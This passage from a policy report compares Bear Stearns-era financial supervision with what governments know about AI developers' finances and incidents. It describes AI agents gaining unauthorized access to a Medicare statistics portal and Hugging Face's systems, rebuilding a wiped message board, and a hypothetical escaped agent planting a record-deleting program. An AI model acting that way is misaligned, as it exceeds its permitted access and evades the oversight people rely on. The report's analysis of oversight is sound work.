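In July 2023 the Fed and the other bank regulators issued nonbinding guidance advising banks to prepare to borrow from the discount window and to test their access regularly. In November 2025 the Fed published new operating principles telling its supervisors to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and documentation. At SVB, that focus might have led examiners to prioritize the bond losses and uninsured deposits. But the earliest warnings about the bank's liquidity concerned its stress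 tests and emergency plans, which an examiner could easily have dismissed as procedure.

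## What governments are told about AI companies they may have to step in for

Bear Stearns needed a loan, so the dispute over what the Fed knew was about the bank's funding. An AI developer might also run out of cash, and a government might have to step in because the company's failure could hurt lenders, suppliers and customers. Officials would then need to know about the company's cash and contracts. But a government might also have to step in if one of the company's systems caused harm that officials had to stop, however much cash the company had, and that would require information about how the system behaves.

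### Who would provide money

The Dodd-Frank Act would keep the Fed from lending to a single AI developer as it lent to Bear Stearns. The Fed could still support banks or credit markets that the developer's failure had damaged. The Treasury would generally need Congress to provide money or authorize a guarantee.

The Financial Stability Oversight Council can put a nonbank under the Fed's supervision only if at least 85 percent of the company's revenue or assets is financial. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, sell access to AI models, so they do not meet that test.

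In the European Union, a national government would pay for any aid, and the European Commission would have to approve it. The European Central Bank could lend to banks that had lost money. In the United Kingdom, the Treasury would decide whether to spend public money, and the Bank of England could lend to financial firms. Since OpenAI and Anthropic are American, European authorities would more likely have to support their own lenders than either company.

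These authorities know more about the lenders than about the developers. Large US banks report individual corporate loans of $1 million or more to the Fed, and the European Central Bank collects similar data from euro area banks. Private credit funds, which lend investors' money outside the banking system, report to the SEC in much less detail. A data center's owner may also borrow through a separate company and repay the loan with rent from an AI developer. A search for loans to the developer would then miss the debt.

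### What the developers' accounts show

Anthropic published its finances on 26 October 2026 in an S-1, the prospectus a company files with the SEC before selling shares to the public. It listed on Nasdaq in November. OpenAI submitted a draft S-1 in June, but the filing was confidential (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*). OpenAI has since moved its listing to 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*.

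The Anthropic figures below come from its amended S-1, as reported in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The OpenAI figures come from a company presentation that the Financial Times saw, as summarized in CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 | $36 billion expected for 2026 |
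| Cash | $131.8 billion on 30 September 2026, including short-term investments | No current figure; the $122 billion raised in March should last until 2028 |
| Computing and infrastructure | About $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for this purpose | About $856 billion in planned spending to the end of 2030 |
| Due within 12 months | $69.8 billion | Not public |

Anthropic's computing figure is a total of signed contracts, while OpenAI's is a spending forecast that may include capacity it has not yet ordered. A New York Times tally put Anthropic's agreements at up to $807 billion, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, but some were conditional and the final cost could be lower. A government considering a rescue would need to know which payments Anthropic could cancel and how much cancelling them would cost.

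Anthropic appears to have enough cash in the short term. The cash it held in September was almost twice its commitments for the next year, and it raised another $107.3 billion in November. Its $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026 is a poor guide to its need for cash, because $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares, which rose in value as the company did. The operating loss was only $693 million.

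OpenAI depends much more on its forecasts. It expects to take in $840 billion from 2026 to 2030 and spend $856 billion on computing. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* reports that it expects to spend another $262 billion on everything else. That leaves a shortfall of $278 billion. If revenue were 20 percent lower and costs stayed the same, the shortfall would be $446 billion. OpenAI could presumably cut some spending in response, but an outsider cannot tell how much without seeing its contracts.

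The forecasts also change quickly. In February, OpenAI gave investors a figure of about $600 billion for computing, which rose to $856 billion in its July deck (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Over roughly the same period, its projected shortfall fell from $305 billion in a May forecast to $278 billion.

None of the OpenAI figures is audited. Reuters said in *OpenAI expects to burn through almost $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* that it could not immediately verify the FT's report. OpenAI declined to comment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI projects burning through $354 billion by 2030*, whose headline gives the amount in Singapore dollars. A presentation to investors is better evidence than a rumor, but it is meant to attract money.

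Anthropic's figures are more reliable because investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus. US rules require an outside auditor to check the annual accounts, but not interim figures such as the September cash balance. As a listed company, Anthropic must now publish accounts every quarter and report certain events, such as the end of a major contract, within four business days.

The SEC probably knows more about OpenAI than any other US agency does, because a draft S-1 normally contains audited annual accounts. But its staff read drafts to check that investors will get adequate information, and they do not monitor the company's cash. OpenAI's June draft may also be out of date if the company has not revised it.

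### The dispute over a federal backstop

On 5 November 2025, a year before these figures appeared, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the US government could help finance the company's spending on chips. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a "federal backstop for chip investment", she answered "Exactly", according to Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won't Get a Bailout*.

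Dataconomy's *Altman rejects idea of federal bailout after CFO floats backstop proposal* (2025) quotes Friar's reasoning that a guarantee would lower the cost of borrowing and raise the "loan-to-value", the amount a company can borrow against an asset. Suppose a lender will lend $60 against chips worth $100 because it fears that newer chips will soon make them less valuable. If the government promises to cover part of any loss, the lender may lend $80 at a lower interest rate. The government then bears much of the risk that the chips lose value. To price the guarantee, it would have to know what the chips could be resold for and who had agreed to rent them.

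Friar withdrew the remark within hours, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word had "muddied the point". The next day, chief executive Sam Altman said that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025).

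David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, promised "no federal bailout for AI". He wrote that the United States had at least five major developers of advanced models, and that if one failed, others would take its place. ITPro reported his comments in *Governments should not pick winners or losers*.

Sacks's argument is persuasive about the service. A business that uses ChatGPT could probably switch to a competitor, though not overnight. But the competitor would not have to take over the failed developer's leases or repay its lenders. It might also be in trouble for the same reason, for example if customers throughout the industry had spent less than expected. A government that refuses to save the developer may still have to deal with the banks that lent to it, and would need information on the developer's debts to know which banks those are.

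### Official work on the risk from AI debt

Elizabeth Warren and three other senators raised this problem with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in a letter of 22 January 2026. They asked the Financial Stability Oversight Council to investigate, according to Finance News Network's *Senators Call for AI Debt Probe*. The senators wrote that technology companies had paid for AI investments from profits or by selling shares, but now relied increasingly on private lenders and complex debt. They warned that if revenue did not grow fast enough, the losses could spread among connected financial institutions.

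The Bank of England had already examined the risk in its *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025, which cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years. About half the money would come from outside the large technology companies, mostly as debt. The Bank warned that losses on this lending could threaten financial stability if AI companies' share prices fell sharply. The report is useful for understanding the whole market, but it does not show how much any one lender would lose if OpenAI stopped paying.

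The damage could also spread through owners and suppliers. Amazon and Google each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offering price, and both sell it computing power. If Anthropic failed, each would lose both a large investment and a large customer. Investors can learn about these ties from public filings, but they have much less information about private loans.

In a draft resolution in October 2026, House Democrats said that the financing terms of many data centers were not public and that federal regulators had avoided close scrutiny of the industry's debt. The draft also called on Congress to refuse any extra funds to companies or financial institutions that faced collapse because of AI, according to Common Dreams' *We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself*. Its sponsors had not introduced it when that report was published. A promise to refuse funds may make lenders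 more careful if they believe it, but, as with Bear Stearns, it does not justify collecting less data.

In November Trump personally intervened at Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI. The company had lost about $1.5 trillion in market value after a scandal around its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Trump pressed the board to reinstate Huang, and on 23 November the shares regained nearly $1 trillion, according to a second report by Common Dreams, a progressive news site. The former Labor Secretary Robert Reich said Nvidia had officially become too big to fail.

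Nvidia received no public money, so "bailout" is a loose term for this. But the episode suggests that a president may act on share prices, which are public, long before any agency has worked out who would lose money and how much.

### Who would act in an emergency

If an AI system caused harm, financial authorities would have little to do at first. No US federal law puts one agency in charge. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would probably help the operators of damaged computer systems, the FBI would investigate, and the White House would coordinate. None of them has a standing right to a developer's internal safety records.

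The European Commission has much clearer authority through its AI Office. Under the EU AI Act, it can order the provider of a general-purpose AI model to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. In the UK, the Cabinet Office would coordinate the response, and the National Cyber Security Centre would deal with any cyberattack. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models but cannot order a developer to change one.

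An emergency order to suspend a model could also create a financial problem. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, about $5.7 billion a month. The company could afford to lose a month of revenue, but a longer suspension might alarm its lenders and suppliers. An official considering such an order would therefore want some of the same figures as a financial regulator.

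### Incident reports required by law

California and the EU already require AI developers to report some incidents, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027.

| Law | Recipient | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | California Office of Emergency Services | Harm from a "catastrophic risk"; death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model; a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery |
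| New York's RAISE Act | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Similar to California's | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |
| EU AI Act | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law | "Without undue delay" |
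| EU code of practice | AI Office | The Act's serious incidents | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for most others |

Under California's definition, a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

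Another provision of SB 53 may be more useful for prevention. It requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The office may pass incident reports to the federal government but does not have to, so federal officials could learn of an incident later than California officials, or not at all.

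The EU's rules on serious incidents apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for the most capable ones. The code of practice is voluntary, but developers that don't sign it must show in another way that they comply with the Act. Those that sign also send the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model. These documents give officials some idea, before anything goes wrong, of what a model can do.

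Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce these duties. It can request documents and information under Article 91 of the Act, and must state the purpose of each request, the information required and a deadline. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, the maximum would be about $1.1 billion, based on its expected 2026 revenue. The highest penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

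The Commission could demand the records of an incident it had read about in the news, but it would have trouble asking about one that only the developer had noticed.

The UK has no comparable law for AI developers. British cybersecurity rules can require the operator of an essential service to report an attack, but the operator may not realize that an AI agent was responsible.

### Voluntary channels

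Much of what governments know about advanced models comes from agreements that companies can end. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The UK's institute also tests models with the companies' cooperation. These tests can show that a model is able to break into a computer system, but not that a copy of it has done so.

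Somebody working inside the company has a better chance of noticing. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. He committed Anthropic to this, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read Anthropic's prospectus as confirming that the company would take this step alone but would slow development only if the rest of the industry did too. How useful the pledge is to a government depends on whether the evaluators may report to that government without the company's permission.

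On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could find that a company had been slow to report incidents, but normally only after the event.

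Securities filings have become another source of safety information. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. It also warned investors that its use of AI in its own research might improve its models faster than its safety measures, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. These disclosures are public and legally binding in a way that a pledge is not, but they don't replace directly telling the agency that would have to respond.

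### The Medicare portal incident

An incident in Australia shows how long a warning can take when a company has no duty to report. In an internal test in June 2026, OpenAI assigned an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to research public spending on medicine. The agent gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and reached non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

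The dates below come mainly from government emails and messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Times are Australian.

| Date in 2026 | Who knew |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | Nobody at OpenAI or in the government, as far as the records show |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia mailbox for security tips from the public |
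| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia's cybersecurity team finds the email |
| 15 September | The team confirms the problem, tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the digital intelligence agency, and takes the portal offline |
| 17 September | Senior advisers to the responsible minister |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cybersecurity coordinator |

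The prime minister's office therefore learned of the incident 92 days after it happened. There were three delays, each with a different remedy. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least 29 more to report it, and the government took another 9 to pass the news to the prime minister's office.

OpenAI found the incident during a review of billions of past test and training runs. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the time between the incident and its discovery. The government would have needed some assurance that OpenAI was checking its agents' actions as they happened.

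OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That is a reasonable excuse for not sending a complete account, but a short preliminary warning would have let Services Australia begin its own checks. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also criticized the company for writing to a public mailbox instead of contacting the government directly.

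The government was responsible for much of the last delay. Services Australia did not read the email for almost 36 hours, and after confirming the problem it rated the impact as low. On 19 September an official in the minister's office asked whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute. It had not, because staff had focused on checking the report and securing the system. This was sensible for a small computer breach, but it left out the one body set up to judge whether an AI agent's behavior pointed to a wider problem.

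Probably none of the American or European laws would have required a report if the same thing had happened to a portal in their territory. Nobody was killed or injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the agent did not deceive its developer in the sense that SB 53 requires. The EU code sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition of a serious incident still depends on serious harm. If the incident had qualified, and OpenAI discovered it on 12 August, the deadline would have been 27 August in California and around 15 August in New York, if New York's law had been in force.

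OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome mandatory reporting, and acknowledged that they currently decided for themselves whether to report such incidents. ČT24 reported this, citing Reuters, in *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*.

In November Albanese's government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties on companies that do not "rapidly" report cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government also accepted a recommendation to make developers report when their systems do not behave as intended. Such a rule would cover the Medicare case because reporting would depend on what the system did, not how much harm followed. But the regulator could receive too many trivial reports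 unless the law specifies which kinds of unintended behavior companies must report. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.

### What each body gets and what it lacks

| Body that would act | Data it gets | Data it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| US Treasury and Fed | Large banks' loans; public company filings; limited data on private credit funds | OpenAI's current cash; the cancellation terms of computing contracts; a full list of who would bear the losses |
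| EU governments, the Commission and the European Central Bank | Euro area banks' loans; public filings | US developers' cash forecasts and contracts; many loans from outside the euro area |
| UK Treasury and Bank of England | Data from the banks and insurers the Bank supervises; public filings | The same company data; much of the lending by private funds |
| US federal emergency and security agencies | Results of voluntary tests; whatever companies or states choose to pass on | Any guaranteed notice from the developer |
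| California's Office of Emergency Services | Reports of the most serious incidents; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Incidents with little or no harm; the developer's finances |
| EU AI Office | Reports of serious incidents; safety frameworks and model reports from companies that signed the code; answers to its requests | Less serious incidents it does not know to ask about |
| UK Cabinet Office and National Cyber Security Centre | Results of voluntary tests; reports from some operators of attacked systems | Any report that the law requires from the developer |

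## Whether the Bear Stearns case is a guide for AI oversight

Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Jay Clayton, who heads the task force President Trump set up in October 2026 to coordinate policy on advanced AI, has pointed to the risk-management models of the SEC and the Federal Reserve. Published writers disagree about how much AI oversight can borrow from banking oversight. Some argue that the agency that would have to act if something went wrong should be entitled to receive data beforehand. Others put sound tests and legal authority first, warn about the drawbacks of wide access, or doubt that the comparison holds. They write about AI rather than Bear Stearns, so the links to the 2008 case are this report's inferences unless attributed to a source.

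### A right to the data before the crisis

The Fed saw Bear Stearns's books in detail only on the night the firm was failing. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that to avoid that position with AI, governments need mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and stockpiles of computing hardware, along with protection for whistleblowers. Otherwise a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would start earlier, by having companies tell the government about the largest training runs they plan. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) suggests continuously testing the models that companies use internally and interviewing the companies' technical staff.

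The best evidence for this position is an incident that existing laws handled badly. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the European Union, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

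The US task force has since moved toward requiring developers to report incidents. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website. The task force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The statement named no penalty, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). In its charter, the task force also proposes to examine whether the law should require notification, which suggests that officials doubt it already does.

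The 2008 record is another reason to give an emergency agency a legal right of access to AI developers, though this is an inference. The Fed gained access to the investment banks within days of starting to lend because the firms wanted its money. An AI developer that has lost control of a system needs nothing comparable from an emergency agency, and may fear a lawsuit if it opens its records.

### Judgment and authority

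OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). These engineers knew the company's systems, so a government office that received the same logs would probably have done no better. The Fed might similarly have misread the SEC's figures in 2007.

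Rosenbacke and colleagues also argue that outside evaluators who can only look and warn are not supervisors. A bank supervisor does not depend on the bank for its pay, and it can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and then freeze a product or block a dividend. They found none of these features in Anthropic's plan to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Their own example shows that having powers is not enough, because the Swiss regulator raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

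Dario Amodei of Anthropic has moved toward this position. In June 2026 he wrote that transparency laws were no longer enough and that a government agency should be able to block or withdraw models that pose an unacceptable risk, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He based the proposal on aircraft certification.

An agency with such powers would need many more experts than governments now employ. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* put the money available to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main AI testing body, at $10 million. Bank supervision is also under review. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo 2026) begins with the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and two other banks in 2023, the second to fourth largest bank failures in US history.

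The weak point in this position is the idea that capacity has to come first. The SEC and the Fed wrote much better liquidity scenarios within three months of seeing how Bear Stearns's lenders behaved. If regulators had to design a sound test before collecting data, they would lack the data they need to design it. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* avoids this problem by treating the power to gather information and the discretion to act on it as two parts of one job.

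### What wide access costs

AI developers hold secrets that competitors and foreign governments want. In October 2026 the FBI charged an OpenAI employee with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. The charge is unproven. Each agency that keeps copies of a developer's technical records is another place they could be stolen from.

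In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wrote in December that AI companies were voluntarily letting evaluators in but withholding part of the employee-like access they had promised, to protect their intellectual property.

Fear of exposure can also make reports less honest. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites the Biological Weapons Convention, where worry about trade secrets contributed to under-reporting. It contrasts this with European aviation, where airlines and crews must report certain events, but the rules remove names and protect the person who reports from punishment. So mandatory reports can still be candid if the law is careful about how officials use them.

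In November, officials from the US task force urged agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. Unless that relief depends on a prompt and complete report, a company could receive it while disclosing little about an incident.

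Individual employees may be harder to reassure. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but the company disputed this, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. Either way, their former colleagues have a reason to tell evaluators less.

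The agency that receives the data can also misuse it. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, warns that a government could use safety reports to spy on companies' capabilities, force them to work with its intelligence services, or punish those out of favor. Mehta's remedies include legal limits on how officials use the data and an expiry date for the whole scheme.

Private briefings have a different drawback, which is that banks left out of them don't hear what the officials said. On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced a security project built around a new model, the Treasury and the Fed called in the heads of five large banks. Neither published an account of the meeting, according to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*.

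The last drawback of monitoring, which worried the Fed in 1992, is that it looks like a promise of support. Conti-Brown and Vanatta argue in *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision* that public authorities can never fully hand over the risk that remains when private risk management fails. For AI, the problem probably depends on the kind of data. Lenders would learn nothing about the chance of a bailout from an agency receiving reports of runaway agents, but they might expect one if the Treasury began checking OpenAI's cash every day. This is an inference, but it gives governments a reason to keep safety reports and financial reports in separate channels.

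### Where the comparison with banking fails

Mehta proposes bank-style rules for AI and also gives the clearest list of their limits. Auditors can check a bank's balance sheet, but they have no equivalent account of a model's capability. Nobody continuously prices an AI developer's safety the way a bank's trading partners adjust what they charge it for risk. AI capabilities advance over weeks or quarters, while credit cycles last for years. No central bank stands ready to supply the system with large amounts of cash if the safeguards fail.

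The lack of a measure is the hardest of these problems. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* notes that Cold War arms treaties limited missiles, which satellites could count, whereas nobody can see from outside whether the AI in a data center is training its successor or answering questions about recipes. Even *The Closing Window*, which favors mandatory reporting, accepts that benchmarks often miss important capabilities.

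Mehta's attempt at a measure shows both the appeal and the difficulty. The main score, "effective compute-at-risk", multiplies three numbers:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train the model. A and R both run from 0 to 1. A compares the model's freedom to act with that of the most autonomous system in the industry, and R compares its reach with that of the most widely used model. A hypothetical model with C at 100 and A at 0.8 would score 0.8 in a sealed test environment, with R at 0.01. If it got out and R rose to 0.5, it would score 40.

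The score is lowest just before the escape, because it is calculated as if the seal will hold. Lehman's liquidity pool, which included pledged assets, was misleading for a similar reason. Mehta reduces the problem by setting a minimum value of R for highly capable models, but someone still has to choose it.

A loan also gives a bank in a run the cash it lacks. A hospital whose records an AI agent has deleted has no comparable remedy. Participants in a US government workshop noted that isolating one computer may not stop an agent that can use several connected services, and that investigators may be unable to reproduce what it did, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. But an agency that cannot undo the harm has more need to hear about the danger in time. Mehta likewise concludes that the lack of a rescue tool is an argument for earlier information.

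### The comparison item by item

The pairings below are inferences, except for the likeness between embedded evaluators and bank examiners, which Anthropic itself has drawn.

| Bear Stearns and Lehman | Nearest AI counterpart | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity pool | A developer's ability to confine its systems and shut them down | It has no agreed unit, and a capable system may get around the safeguards |
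| Run speed: over $10 billion in a day | The time from an agent's first unauthorized act to serious harm | A firm sees withdrawals the same day; an agent's acts can go unnoticed for weeks |
| Voluntary supervision under the CSE program | The White House accord and embedded evaluators | Investment banks got a better capital calculation and easier terms in Europe; developers gain mainly reputation |
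| On-site staff: two New York Fed employees per firm | Six researchers from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, at Anthropic | The Fed could refuse to lend; METR cannot stop a model |
| The 2008 memorandum | The incident-reporting process that the US task force is designing | The SEC already held the data; no federal agency has a standing right to a developer's safety records |

Staffing has drawn the most comment. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

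The Lehman case suggests that the number of staff matters less than Krell thinks. The New York Fed's small team at Lehman spotted the problem with the pledged assets but had no duty to tell the SEC. Six researchers at Anthropic could also find an important problem, but what happened next would depend on whom they were required to tell.

The evaluators' independence may be a bigger difficulty. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) suggested that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Regulators paid by the government would not have Accenture's conflict of interest, but the government would still have to find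 the experts.

AI developers' own promises are worded much like the memorandum, in which the SEC and the Fed promised each other to "endeavor". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 50 percent for its commitment to share information with governments, because the text relied on words such as "may" and "aim to". A better agreement between agencies can fix how they share information with each other, but getting that information from developers in the first place requires a law.

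### Rewriting the main data clause

In paragraph 11 of the memorandum, the SEC promised the Fed data only on request. Under a similar agreement for AI, an institute that tests models would give an emergency agency information on developers' safeguards and incidents only when asked. The illustrative version below is stricter, and it assumes that a law already requires developers to report to the institute.

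1. For each developer, the institute will keep and send to the agency a list of the AI systems that can act outside a test environment. The list will give each system's access to outside networks and equipment, its latest results in tests for dangerous capabilities, and the telephone number of a person who can shut it down.
2. The institute will send the list on the first working day of each month, with a summary of near misses, and will report any major change within 24 hours.
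3. The institute will telephone the agency within one hour of learning that an AI system has entered or damaged an outside system without permission, or that a developer cannot confirm that it has stopped a system that exceeded its limits. The institute will not wait to verify the report, but will say what it has not verified.
4. The call will go to a duty officer who is available at all hours. If the officer does not acknowledge it within 15 minutes, the institute will call the head of the agency.
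5. Reports will not contain source code, users' data or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The agency may use them only to prevent or limit harm. It may warn the owners of affected systems at once, and will tell the institute when it does.

The trigger in point 3 differs from the official US definition. In October three federal agencies published voluntary practices that define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed actions by an AI agent that break its operator's limits. An action does not count as uninstructed if an outsider tricked the agent into it, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. That distinction helps researchers who want to know whether the agent broke the limits on its own, but an emergency agency has to warn the hospital in either case.

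Near misses are in the monthly summary because experts disagree about whether all of them should be reported. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) says some experts want reports of every incident and near miss because they may reveal a pattern, while others fear that agencies could not cope with the volume. Confirmed break-ins seem rare enough to report by telephone. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts after the Hugging Face attack and found four break-ins.

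The one-hour limit is much shorter than the deadlines in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), which suggests 24 hours for the most severe incidents and 15 days for the mildest. Those deadlines suit a developer's written report, but one agency can call another without doing any analysis first. Point 4 is meant to prevent another unread email like the one in the Medicare case.

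### A hypothetical incident, hour by hour

Suppose an AI agent under test escapes at midnight and uses a stolen password to enter a company that runs appointment software for hospitals. The agent leaves a program there that will start deleting records 14 hours later. The developer behaves the same way in both versions.

| Hour | With the 2008 wording | With the redrafted clause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent enters the software company's system | The same |
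| 2 | The developer detects the escape and shuts the agent down | The same |
| 4 | The developer tells the institute, which starts to verify the report | The developer tells the institute |
| 5 | The institute is still checking | The institute telephones the duty officer |
| 6 | The institute is still checking | The duty officer warns the software company |
| 9 | The institute is still checking | The company finds the program and removes it |
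| 14 | The program starts deleting records | No records are lost |
| 15 | Hospitals report the failure to the agency | |
| 16 | The agency asks the institute, which tells it about the agent | |
| 18 | The institute agrees that the agency may pass on the details | |
| 21 | The company removes the program | |

Nobody in the middle column breaks the agreement, because the old wording lets the institute decide when to give a warning. A more anxious official could have telephoned at hour 4 and met the new clause's standard. The redraft makes the result depend less on which official is on duty.

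The time to spare is

S = H − (D + R + P + F)

where H is the hour at which the harm begins, D is the time the developer needs to detect the escape, R the time it takes to report it, P the time the warning takes to pass from the institute to the company at risk, and F the time the company needs for the repair. With the redrafted clause, S is 14 − (2 + 2 + 2 + 3), or 5 hours. With the old wording P is 14 hours, so S is minus 7, and the program deletes records for seven hours.

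The clause shortens only P. If the program had started at hour 8, the company would have been an hour late even with the new clause, though it would have lost far fewer records. If the developer had needed 54 days to notice, as OpenAI may have in the Medicare case, the clause would have prevented nothing.

Governments could run exercises to replace these invented times with measured ones. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests that developers share their own loss scenarios with officials for such exercises. A first exercise could measure how long the agency takes to answer a phone call.

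### What the disagreement turns on

How useful the Bear Stearns case is as a guide for AI oversight depends largely on whether anyone can measure the danger in advance. At Bear Stearns, comparing overnight borrowing with cash would have revealed it. If tests before July 2026 had singled out the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, the case for giving governments a right to test results would be much stronger. If not, the monthly list in the redrafted clause would mainly provide contact details, and most of its value would lie in the one-hour call.

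The SEC's daily figures would have given the Fed two or three days' warning before the Bear Stearns rescue, whereas OpenAI had about two months between the first signs and the audit. This suggests that governments would gain more from people who can interpret odd behavior than from faster reports. Faster reports could become more important, though, because the agents worked quickly once they had learned what to do. After OpenAI wiped the message board they had used, the agents built another within days of the evaluations restarting.

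It is also uncertain how the recipient would act. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors had the right findings but moved too slowly. In June 2026 the White House moved quickly after Amazon reported a way around the safeguards of an Anthropic model. It used export controls to shut down two of the company's models on a Friday evening, and they were still off a week later. Mowshowitz, a critic of the decision, wrote in *AI #173* that the method amounted to asking the model to fix faulty code, and that other models on the market could find the same weaknesses. The administration thought Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously. But if Mowshowitz is right about the evidence, the government had the information and the power to act, but lacked a trusted body to check the claim before the order went out.
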